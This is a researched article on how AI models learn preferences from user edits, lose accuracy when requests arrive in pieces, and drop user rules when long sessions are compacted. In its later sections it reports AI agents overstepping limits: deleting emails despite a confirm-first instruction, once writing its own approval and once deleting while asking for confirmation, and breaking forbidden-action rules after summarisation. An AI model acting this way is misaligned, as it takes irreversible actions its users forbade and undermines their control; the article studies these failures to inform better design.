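Feedback reaches the bound only if every response is equally likely. If Amina gives nine drafts out of ten a thumbs up, each rating carries 0.47 bits on average. Her edits also carry far fewer than 21 bits, because some changes, such as replacing "donors" with "members", are much more likely than others.

The larger difficulty is that these bits may have nothing to do with what the assistant needs to know. Let X be that unknown and F the feedback, and let H(F) be the average information in the feedback, whatever it concerns. Then

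I(X;F) ≤ H(F) ≤ log₂ N

Suppose the assistant needs to know whether "members" is right for every future letter or only for this one. Amina would change "donors" to "members" in either case, so the assistant learns nothing about that question from her edit, and I(X;F), the mutual information between the answer and the edit, is zero. If the assistant asks "Should I write 'members' in every letter?", her yes or no carries at most 1 bit, but it answers the question. Correcting a spelling mistake can carry as many bits as correcting "donors" and reveal nothing about her wishes beyond correct spelling.

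### What an edit is evidence of

Edits are still attractive as feedback, because people make them anyway. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a framework called PRELUDE for inferring preferences from them, and a method called CIPHER that works as follows:

1. The assistant writes a draft and the user edits it.
2. If the edit is larger than a set threshold, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain it, such as "bullet points".
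3. The program stores this description with a numerical representation of the task's content.
4. For a new task, it finds the descriptions from the most similar earlier tasks, combines them and adds the result to the prompt.

GPT-4 simulated the user, with hidden preferences that depended on the type of document. CIPHER reduced editing, measured in tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, by 31% across 200 summary tasks and by 73% across 200 email tasks.

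The program could reduce editing without correctly identifying the preference behind the edits. In the version with the fewest email edits, the inferred description was closest to the true preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four possibilities. Another version identified the preference more often (49%) but needed more editing, although results varied widely between runs. One method that applied a single general preference everywhere led to about a third more editing of summaries than learning nothing.

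Gao and colleagues also had three people edit a small set of summaries. On average, they changed a total of 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in those from a system that knew the true preference. But the researchers had told the editors which preference to apply, so the test shows little about how well CIPHER would infer a person's own wishes.

In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) followed up this work by using edits to train the model itself. They point out that one edit can serve as an example of a good answer, as a sign that the new version beats the old one, or as a measure of how bad the draft was. An edit that fixes only part of a draft may not suit all three uses. If Amina corrects the greeting of a letter and then runs out of time, her version is better than the assistant's, but it isn't the letter she wanted. The experiments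 used simulated users, so they didn't cover edits cut short by lack of time.

A missing edit is even harder to interpret. When the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used as if the user had confirmed it. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) likewise prompts the model to infer preferences from changes that users made or didn't make. But in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people asked to edit a paragraph until it reflected their opinion made far fewer and smaller edits than the researchers expected. Some may have agreed with the paragraph, and others may have decided it was close enough.

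Software also has to decide which edits to learn from. The email prompt in *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system for organising work with other people, instructs the model to learn from changes to format and style but ignore changes to content, such as dates. This makes sense for dates, which will be different next time, but the same filter might discard "members", a content change that Amina wants to keep. A short explanation would make clear that the change should last. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on why people edit, reports that combining a category of edit with an explanation in ordinary words improves the revisions a system produces.

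### How firmly a preference holds

Suppose Amina cuts a draft letter down to one page. She may have a fixed printing budget, or she may just like short letters. Her edit doesn't show which, so it doesn't show whether the letter can run longer in a month when a founding member dies and the obituary needs another half page.

Hear2Act builds this difference into its simulated users, who each have one hard constraint, one strong preference and one moderate preference. Someone looking for a cheap flight might insist on flying nonstop, strongly prefer a short journey and moderately prefer to travel by day. People can type such rankings, but they aren't always right about their own priorities. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people made 750 choices between situations in which they might want help with a draft. Participants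 ranked urgency as most important, but it had almost no relation to their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take.

Predictions from people's stated priorities were right 57.7% of the time, and predictions from patterns in their choices 61.3%. The difference is real but small, and the choices were between imagined situations. Behaviour doesn't show preferences very clearly either. Asking Amina for a rating from 1 to 10 probably wouldn't help her much. She could instead describe the conflict and say which side takes priority, as in "Keep it to one page, but go over for an obituary."

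### Showing instead of telling

| Instead of typing | When it pays | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Her hands are busy, or her tone matters and the system uses it | What caused the hesitation or annoyance |
| Selecting or dragging | The thing is easy to touch and hard to describe | What should happen to it, unless the action shows that |
| Editing the draft | The fix is quicker to make than to explain | Whether it applies next time |
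| Giving an example | She recognises the right style but can't describe it | Which features to copy |
| Demonstrating the task | The procedure has many small steps | Why she took each step, and what to do when something differs |
| Letting software watch the screen | The relevant context is spread over many programs | Whether an action reflects a lasting wish |

An example conveys many features at once, including accidental ones. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) describes a method that infers a written list of preferences from samples and refines it over several rounds. In one case, the true preferences included archaic language and a podcast style. By the fourth round, the list contained both, but it also included themed episode titles and "poetic conclusions", which were not true preferences. Similarly, if last month's letter opened with an apology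 for arriving late, Amina's assistant might copy the apology into every later letter.

A demonstration has a similar weakness. Amina could let software record her as she picks the mailing list, sends a test copy to herself and then sends the letter. The recording wouldn't show whether she always sends a test copy as a precaution or did it only this once because the pictures had gone missing.

Software that records the screen requires the least effort from Amina. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes a program that takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A model that can read images turns the changes into text and describes what the user did across up to ten frames. Another component collects the text of notifications. Such a program could detect that Amina always checks the events calendar before writing, a habit she might never think to mention. It would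 also record messages from members who never agreed to it, and it couldn't easily distinguish an important page that stayed open for ten minutes from one she left open while away from her desk.

Even this system turns what it observes into text. Its proposed audio component would transcribe the user's speech and pass on only the words, so Amina's sigh would disappear again.

### The case for text

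Turning signals into text loses detail, but it lets a person check the result. Gao and colleagues chose written descriptions of preferences partly so that users could read and change them. Amina can search a conversation for "send", quote her rule back to the assistant and show a colleague what she asked for. She can't do that with a tone of voice that influenced a decision inside a model. Xu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in voice systems. Cascades lose prosody but leave intermediate steps that people can inspect. Models that work directly with speech keep more cues, but their decisions are harder to trace.

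Text can also work better than audio. In Mangla's test, a text-only model given a written description of the caller's voice acted correctly on 76% of emotional calls, while no audio system exceeded 57% without help. The comparison favors text because the model was given the correct description, but it shows that writing can preserve a vocal cue.

AI systems can misread a voice, and the speaker may never learn what the system inferred. In the study by Bartelds and colleagues, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash described a calm caller as distressed in 15 of 20 runs. GPT Realtime 2 named a speaker's accent correctly in at most one of 15 attempts per voice, usually giving the country mentioned in the text instead. Many people would find such guesses intrusive even when they were right, because they had not chosen to share that information as they would by typing it.

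Text conveys only what a person notices and bothers to write, which is a good reason to collect other signals but a weak reason to act on them directly. An assistant can treat a hesitation or an edit as a reason to ask, and record the answer in words. After Amina changes "donors" to "members", it might ask, "Should I use 'members' in every letter?" She might reply with an exception that her edit could not have revealed: "Yes, except when we write to the foundation that paid for the roof, because they really are donors."

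## Keeping instructions and corrections in force during one conversation

Amina has told the assistant to write "members" in every letter except those to the foundation that paid for the roof. The application sends this instruction with every later call in the session, so the model hasn't lost it yet. The model might still not follow it, because it also receives everything that came before the instruction, including a draft that thanks "our donors" four times.

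Most chat applications add a correction to the conversation without removing the text it corrects. The model receives the wrong draft, the correction and the new draft together and has to work out which still applies. A later message can also seem to override an earlier rule. If Amina typed "show me every draft before sending it" and later "great, let's get this out today", the assistant could take the second message as permission to send a draft she hasn't seen. A sentence in the middle of a long conversation may also have less effect than the same sentence at the beginning or end.

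### The same request in pieces

In an ordinary conversation, nobody knows how well the assistant would have done if the user had said everything at once. To find out, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, took requests with known answers and changed only how the user presented them. One example, from the first version of the paper (Laban and colleagues, 2025), asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for the snowball fight, then gives his speed, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

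The experiment worked as follows:

1. A language model cut each complete request into pieces, with the overall aim first, and reworded them as chat messages.
2. The researchers tested the pieces together in a single message. They dropped any request on which the average score fell below 80% of the score for the original wording, and checked the rest by hand.
3. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever suited the conversation. Nobody told the assistant that more was coming.
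4. A program scored every complete answer the assistant gave and counted the best one. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out.

The six tasks, each with 90 to 120 requests, were writing Python functions, database queries and calls to other programs, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising documents with citations. The 15 models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten runs per combination produced more than 200,000 conversations in total.

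Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average on complete requests. Its scores, out of 100, were:

| Task | Complete request | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to other programs | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Cited summaries | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

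The middle column is the control. Across all models, putting the pieces in one message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording did little harm. Spreading them over several turns lowered performance by an average of 39%. Stronger models lost about the same share of their performance as weaker ones, and the two that reason before answering (o3 and DeepSeek-R1) did no better.

Both versions of the paper report the 39%, although a figure in the 2025 version gives 35%. The introductions also describe a fall from 90% to 65%, which is a relative loss of only 28% and doesn't match the table of results.

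### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues split the loss into two parts by comparing the ten runs of each request:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. Suppose a model averages 60 out of 100 on ten pass-or-fail requests. If it always solves six and never solves the other four, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it solves each of nine requests in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth request, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

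When the requests arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by an average of 16% (15% in one of the paper's figures) and unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between good and bad runs of the same request averaged about 50 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mostly became less reliable and only slightly less able.

That conclusion depends partly on how aptitude and unreliability are measured. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, and on those a request solved in three runs out of ten gets the same aptitude (100) and unreliability (100) as one solved in eight. A model could therefore get much worse at nearly everything and still appear mainly unreliable. Either way, a conversation that has gone wrong doesn't prove that the model can't do the task, and another attempt may succeed.

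### How earlier text interferes

Many of the failures followed an early guess. In the Python and maths tasks, the model averaged 30.9 points when it first gave a complete answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. These conversations may have differed in other ways, so the timing may not explain the whole gap. But a model that answers early has to fill in missing details with assumptions, which stay in the transcript and may conflict with what the user says next.

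The models also tended to build on their old answers instead of discarding them. In four tasks, the last attempts in split conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete requests. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer. Amina might see something similar if she asked for a warmer letter, then a shorter one, then one about the annual meeting, and got a letter that still contained parts of all three drafts.

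The closest parallel to her approval rule comes from the summary task, where the instructions limited summaries to 300 words. Models largely kept to the limit when they received everything in one message, but often exceeded it when the information arrived over several turns. Laban and colleagues trimmed the overlong summaries before scoring them, so the 39% doesn't include this failure.

The same task shows how unevenly models use a conversation. The user supplied documents in random order, two per turn. In summaries written after eight turns, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third. The imbalance was typically smaller in stronger models. Every conversation in the study took fewer than 20,000 tokens, a fiftieth of the largest context windows mentioned earlier, so the models weren't running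 out of context space.

How much is lost depends on what a new message changes. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores didn't fall, presumably because each new sentence left the earlier translation valid. By the same reasoning, adding a news item at the end of Amina's letter should be fairly safe, and changing who the letter is addressed to should be riskier because it affects every paragraph. The study didn't include open-ended writing, so this is an inference.

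### Repeating what the user said

Laban and colleagues tried two remedies on the four pass-or-fail tasks. The first repeated all the earlier pieces in each user message. The second added a final message saying that the model's answers had been wrong, listing every piece again and asking for another attempt.

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.0 | 86.8 |
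| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per turn, then a full recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Both remedies helped, but neither raised the score to the single-message level. The recap is more informative because it gave the model the same pieces as the single message. GPT-4o still scored 14.3 points lower when the recap followed the old conversation, even though it had also had several earlier chances to answer correctly.

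Two simpler measures did very little. Warning GPT-4o in the system prompt that the user might not provide everything at once raised its score from 59.1 to 60.2. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, made answers to complete requests much more consistent. But in split conversations, where one different word early on can change everything after it, unreliability stayed at about 30 points.

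### Newer models

Later tests have reproduced the loss, though its size varies. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated the four pass-or-fail tasks with GPT-5.2, whose reported average score fell from 92.7 on complete requests to 48.5 on split ones. The four individual scores for complete requests average 91.1, not 92.7. The reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's score fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

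The losses were smaller for factual questions that require several steps. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Splitting a question across several messages lowered the average score by 17% when models answered from memory. When a search system supplied documents, the loss was 11.7% if the system searched with all the user's messages and 16.3% if it used only the latest one. An assistant that searched Amina's files only for "members, not donors" would likewise be ignoring her earlier messages.

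*Found in Conversation* (2026) also reproduced the loss, with drops of at least 31%, and then trained models to avoid it. The training recovered 75% to 100% of the loss, although the smallest model got worse at complete requests. The problem is therefore not permanent in language models, and companies may already be reducing it. These tests don't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, so the size of the current loss is uncertain.

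### Is the model lost, or has it misread the user?

Liu and colleagues accept the measurements but dispute the explanation. They argue that an early guess is reasonable behaviour for a model trained to be helpful, and that the problem is how the model interprets the next message. The simulated users rarely object to a wrong answer. They supply the next piece of the request, and the model treats the lack of objection as approval. If Amina responded to the "Dear donors" draft with "also mention the roof", even her deputy might conclude that the greeting was fine.

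Their remedy puts a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. It reads the conversation and writes out the full request in the user's voice, and the assistant works from that text. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the complete versions of the same requests. One rule is to gather the facts the user supplied and ignore the assistant's replies.

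Rewriting by the mediator raised GPT-5.2's score from 48.5 to 72.6, and all three models recovered more than half of what they had lost. On GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the score on split requests from 53.6 to 73.9, while a summary of the conversation raised it only to 54.7 and a memory store to 56.5.

This is good evidence that rewriting helps, but it only weakly supports misread intent as the cause. The mediator clarifies the request and also removes the old drafts from what the assistant sees, so either change could explain the improvement.

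Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training can't close the gap, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That is true of the early turns, but by the last turn the user has normally supplied every piece, and models given the same pieces in one message get a nearly full score. The mediator couldn't have recovered those details if they weren't in the conversation, and *Found in Conversation* closed most of the gap through training alone.

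Two experiments would distinguish between these explanations. In the first, the simulated user would clearly object to each wrong answer. If the loss occurs because the assistant misreads silence, most of it should disappear. In the second, the assistant would receive the mediator's rewritten request either in a new session or at the end of the old one. If unclear intent is the only problem, the request should work equally well in both sessions. If the old drafts also interfere, it should work worse in the old session.

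The recap in the earlier study comes close to combining the two. It included a statement that the model's answers were wrong and the whole request in one place. This closed about half of the gap between splitting a request across messages and sending it in a single message (55% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-4o-mini). The rest of the gap remained while the old conversation was still in the model's context. This evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right, but it comes from two models from 2024.

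### How often real users object

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the September 2026 version of the data, users of Claude Code pushed back in 45.7% of turns, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

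A model also sorted the sessions by type of user. The most common was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects the details. Others were vague requesters, who leave most decisions to the agent, and mind changers, who switch goals. These labels can't show which kind of user objects most, because the model based them partly on corrections.

Pushback varied more clearly with the subject of the work, reaching 74% in two groups of prompts, one about the visible parts of websites and apps and the other about records in version-control systems. It was more common when people asked for code than when they asked for explanations or tests. It made little difference whether the agent wrote all of the committed code or none of it.

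The figures come with several cautions:

- A small language model labelled the pushback. On 100 prompts that people had also labelled, it correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79% of the time.
- "Correction" includes changes of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead", so half of turns doesn't mean that the agent was wrong half the time.
- Sessions whose work the user threw away entirely don't appear in the data, which probably makes the agents look better than they are.
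- The developers were early users of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own code.

With those reservations, SWE-chat supports the complaint that silent simulated users are unrealistic, at least for programming. Laban and colleagues expect larger losses in real conversations than in their simulation, because real people also forget details, misunderstand and give up. But real people can say "no, that's wrong", which should reduce the loss. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the answer may be different for writing a letter than for writing code.

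### When a corrected error comes back

A user's objection may fix only the next reply. Neither SWE-chat nor the split-request experiments measure whether the error stays corrected after that. SWE-chat does include individual cases of corrections that failed from the start, such as a session in which the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite repeated corrections.

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) provides the closest systematic evidence. It tested six models on 542 programming tasks over eight turns, in which the requirements kept changing. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, the code lost behaviour that had been correct. For five of the six models, the largest losses came in the second or third turn, and later turns rarely restored the lost behaviour. Requests to handle errors or accept a wider range of inputs caused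 the most loss.

Those models broke things that nobody had corrected, so the percentages don't tell Amina how often "donors" will return. The mechanism could still apply to her letter. If she asks for a shorter version, the assistant may rewrite every sentence, and each rewrite is another chance to use the more common word. Let r be the chance that one redraft brings the error back, and suppose that it is the same each time. The chance of at least one relapse in n redrafts is then

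1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 5%, an invented figure, "donors" has a 40% chance of reappearing at least once in ten redrafts. Asking the assistant to change only the second paragraph should leave fewer places for the word to reappear, provided the assistant leaves the rest alone.

### Choosing a repair

Amina can respond to an error in four ways, which differ mainly in what the model receives afterwards.

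| Repair | What the model then receives | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in place | The whole conversation plus the correction | It takes seconds and keeps everything already agreed | The wrong draft stays beside the correction |
| Edit the original message | The edited message and whatever came before it | The wrong draft disappears | Good decisions made later disappear too |
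| Restate the rule | The whole conversation, with the rule near the end | It puts the rule close to the step it governs | Repetition recovered only part of the loss in tests |
| Merge everything and start afresh | One complete request in a new session | A single message kept about 95% of full performance | It takes a few minutes, and anything missing from the request is gone |

Nobody has compared all four directly. The argument for editing is based on the good results of complete requests, and editing is possible only in applications that let users change an earlier message and continue from there. Editing also doesn't undo anything the assistant has already done outside the conversation, such as sending an email.

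A reasonable order to try them in is:

1. If the first reply shows that the request was unclear, edit the request. Nothing of value has followed it yet.
2. If useful work has followed, correct in place. Give the right version and say how far it applies, as in "Write 'members' throughout this letter, including the subject line. Change nothing else."
3. Restate a side constraint just before the step it governs. Before asking for the final version, Amina can write, "Show me the letter and wait for me to reply 'send'."
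4. If an error returns after a clear correction, stop correcting it. Merge everything into one request and start a new session.

A setting that makes the email program wait for her click enforces the approval rule better than any wording, because it works even if the model ignores the rule.

Laban and colleagues suggest asking the assistant to consolidate everything the user has said, and then taking the result to a new conversation. The mediator experiment suggests a refinement, which is to keep the assistant's own guesses out of it. Amina could write:

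> List everything I've asked for in this conversation, including anything I agreed to when you asked. Leave out your own assumptions and earlier drafts.

She should read the list before using it, because a summary can leave things out. She should paste in the latest draft only if she is happy with all of it, because any mistakes in it will carry over into the new session. The exception for the foundation is the item most likely to be missing. She mentioned it only once, in the middle of the conversation, in a reply that began with "Yes" and makes little sense without the assistant's question.

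## What is lost when a long session is summarised

Before starting over, Amina can read the assistant's list of what she wants and add anything missing. In compaction, the application continues a long session from a similar summary, usually without asking her to check it. If the summary leaves out her approval rule, the assistant no longer has that rule, though she may still see it when she scrolls up.

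### How a summary replaces the history

Compaction starts once the history fills a set share of the context window. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as

ℓ(H) ≥ α × L

Here ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the context limit and α is the set share. With a limit of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, compaction starts at 102,400 tokens. Coding agents usually wait until 90% or 95%, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. What follows is much the same in most products:

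1. The application sends the history to a model, often the one already doing the work, with an instruction to summarise it.
2. The model writes the summary.
3. The application starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some applications also copy over the latest messages word for word. The design in *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) keeps the original task instruction as well.
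4. When the new history reaches the threshold, the model summarises the old summary together with everything that has happened since.

The instruction in step 1 varies between products. Anthropic's default is to record anything that would help the work continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with no mention of the user's rules. The Pi prompt, which the open-source assistant OpenClaw uses, has a section for constraints and preferences.

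Summaries grow much more slowly than the histories they cover. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise histories of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. The histories grew 48-fold, but the average summary only tripled, from 981 to 3,015 tokens, so its length fell from about 48% of the original to about 3%. Asking for a "very detailed" summary made little difference. When each model summarised the same history ten times, the summaries generally differed more from one another as the history grew, so whether Amina's rule gets into the summary is partly luck.

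The model also has to choose what to keep before anyone knows what will matter, as *KVMem* (2026) points out. If Amina said that the letter must fit on one page except when it includes an obituary, the exception may look trivial until a founding member dies. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries lose exact values and exceptions first and keep the general pattern.

Repeated summaries compound the loss because each one works from the last and not from the original conversation, so a rule that one summary omits stays lost unless someone states it again. If each summary keeps a rule with probability s, the chance that the rule is still there after k summaries is

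sᵏ

With s = 0.9, that is 35% after ten summaries. The instructions for summarising can increase the loss. OpenClaw's prompt for a second summary, reproduced in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), tells the model to "prune stale, duplicate, or superseded details". An approval rule that nobody has mentioned for eighty messages could easily look stale. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of summaries, because a mistake in one summary also influences what goes into the next. Methods that keep the original text should avoid this, since they can go back to it.

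### Cutting and clearing instead

Truncation, or dropping the oldest messages, is cheaper than summarising and leaves the remaining text exact, but it would remove Amina's approval rule first.

Another option is to clear old tool outputs, such as the contents of files and web pages the assistant has opened. The application replaces each one with a short placeholder and keeps the conversation around it. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared this with summarising in coding agents and found clearing just as efficient. When Salle and colleagues combined clearing with summaries, task scores stayed close to those with summaries alone. Clearing suits Amina's case because her rule is in a message, which the application would keep. The assistant would lose the text of last year's newsletters, but it could open them again.

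| Method | What disappears | A rule in the first message | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The oldest messages | Disappears first, unless the application protects that message | Nothing before the cut is available |
| Clearing tool outputs | The contents of old files, searches and pages | Stays, word for word | It frees little space in a session that is mostly conversation |
| Summarising | The original wording of everything summarised | Depends on the summary | It takes time, and the losses are hard to predict |

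Some systems use all three methods. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system of research agents, first shortens long tool results and then summarises. If the text still doesn't fit, it drops the oldest two-thirds of the messages and summarises the rest. If every attempt at a summary fails, it keeps only the assistant's last response, cut to 4,000 characters.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues tested an instruction much like Amina's. They were following up on a report that OpenClaw had deleted the emails of an alignment director at Meta in February 2026, even though the director had told it to confirm before acting.

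Their agent, which ran on gpt-oss-120b, could list, read and delete messages in a mailbox of 460 emails. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". The email tools didn't ask for approval, so only this instruction could prevent a deletion. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the application replaced it with a summary generated using the Pi prompt. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, and never authorised a deletion.

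The agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions before the context was summarised, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left the rule out (37%).

In a second set of 100 sessions, the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions in which the agent deleted emails fell to 13. In one of these, the agent wrote something resembling an approval itself and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and went on to delete eight emails. Repeating the rule restored it to the agent's context in these sessions, but the agent still did not follow it.

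The experiment is smaller than its 100 sessions suggest, because they came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages. Only five of those summaries kept the rule, and all 20 came from one model and one mailbox. The sessions before compaction were at an earlier stage of the task, which may explain some of the difference between 0 and 30. The comparison between 30 and 13 is fairer because both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes.

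### Planting rules in long histories

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues built an evaluation called CONPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints, three of each of five kinds:

- actions, such as showing a message and waiting for approval before sending it
- information the assistant must not reveal or record
- the process it must follow, such as searching the web before answering
- preferences between equally good options, such as metric units
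- the form of the output, such as bullet points

They planted each rule in the histories of 50 ordinary chats, 50 sessions with a tool-using agent and 50 long research tasks. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. After compaction, GPT-5.4 judged whether the summary still contained the rule as an instruction. It agreed with a human on all 50 summaries in a sample. To test whether a model would comply, they then asked it a question with two possible answers, one of which broke the rule.

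The table shows how often the rule was still present for some of the methods:

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

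The average across all eight methods was 17%. Two of them don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. The four that used open models averaged 9%, and the two that used GPT-5.4-mini averaged 50%, although that model was tested fewer times and on longer histories. The 17% depends heavily on which methods the researchers included, so it is not a good estimate of the rate for a typical assistant.

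Length and position mattered a great deal. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, retention in the tool-use histories was:

| Where the user stated the rule | 50,000-token history | 100,000-token history |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last message before compaction | 81% | 80% |

At 10,000 tokens, retention in these histories reached about 90%. Wang and colleagues suggest that distance explains the pattern. The instruction to summarise comes right after the history, so a rule in the last message is close to that instruction however long the history.

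Repeating a rule made it more likely to survive summarisation. Most of the gain came in the first ten repetitions, and it levelled off at around thirty, but few people would state a rule even ten times in one session. Emphasis also helped. In the tool-use histories, with gpt-oss-120b and the Anthropic prompt, putting "This is an important constraint" before a rule raised retention from 9% to 22%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 24%. Summaries tended to keep preferences best and process rules worst, but even with the best open model, retention of preferences averaged only 36% across the three sources.

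Planted rules are artificial, so the researchers also collected 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, along with the long agent sessions that followed. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints, though this test covered only truncation, open models and a tool that deletes less important words.

### Stronger models on long tasks

Salle and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000. They also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but it rarely filled enough of its context to trigger compaction. The agents worked for hours on three benchmarks, in which they had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs or train small language models. The researchers set compaction to start at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

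The threshold made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with larger windows. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the paper benchmark at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Each benchmark had only a few tasks and each setting had only two runs, so small effects could have gone unnoticed.

The summaries dropped the task's rules much more often than was apparent from the scores. In the program benchmark, the agent may not copy the original program, use the internet, or submit anything but an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message, so once the session is summarised, the agent has them only if the summary repeats them. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first summary, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit request for "constraints,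 or preferences that should persist".

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Some of the increase over time probably comes from changes in which models are averaged. At the lowest threshold, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about five times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times, so the later summaries come mostly from the models that drop more. The figures still show that a model can keep working successfully without the rules it started with. Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal doesn't change and the agent can reread its own files to recover most of what the summary left out, although it can't recover the rules that way.

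They then looked at 44 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions described earlier. One model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and checked whether each was in the next summary. It found 81% of them. A second model, from another company, was stricter and put the loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. The loss was very uneven:

| What the user had specified | Share lost |
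|---|---|
| Features to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What it should leave alone or not do | 36.8% |

Losing a constraint doesn't always lead to a violation. Half of the lost constraints never came up again in the session. The agent broke 7 of the 24 that did (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

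In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule and later asked for something it forbade, such as emailing a person outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in the context, but after the session was summarised, they broke it in 30% of runs. In a sample of 81 of these runs, the models never broke the rule when the summary included it and broke it 40% of the time when the summary left it out. Chen kept the summaries very short, which increases the loss, and ended every session with a forbidden request, which is unusual in real sessions.

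### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

The two studies measured different things:

| | CONPACT (17% kept) | SWE-chat sessions (81% kept) |
|---|---|---|
| What shortened the history | Open models, GPT-5.4-mini and two methods that don't write summaries | The models and prompts in Claude Code |
| The rules | 15 rules written by researchers and added to unrelated histories | 269 constraints that users gave for the work they were doing |
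| Kinds of rule | All about how the assistant should behave or respond | More than a third about what to build |
| Position | Once, in the first message | Anywhere before the summary |
| The histories | Mostly separate sessions joined together | Real sessions |
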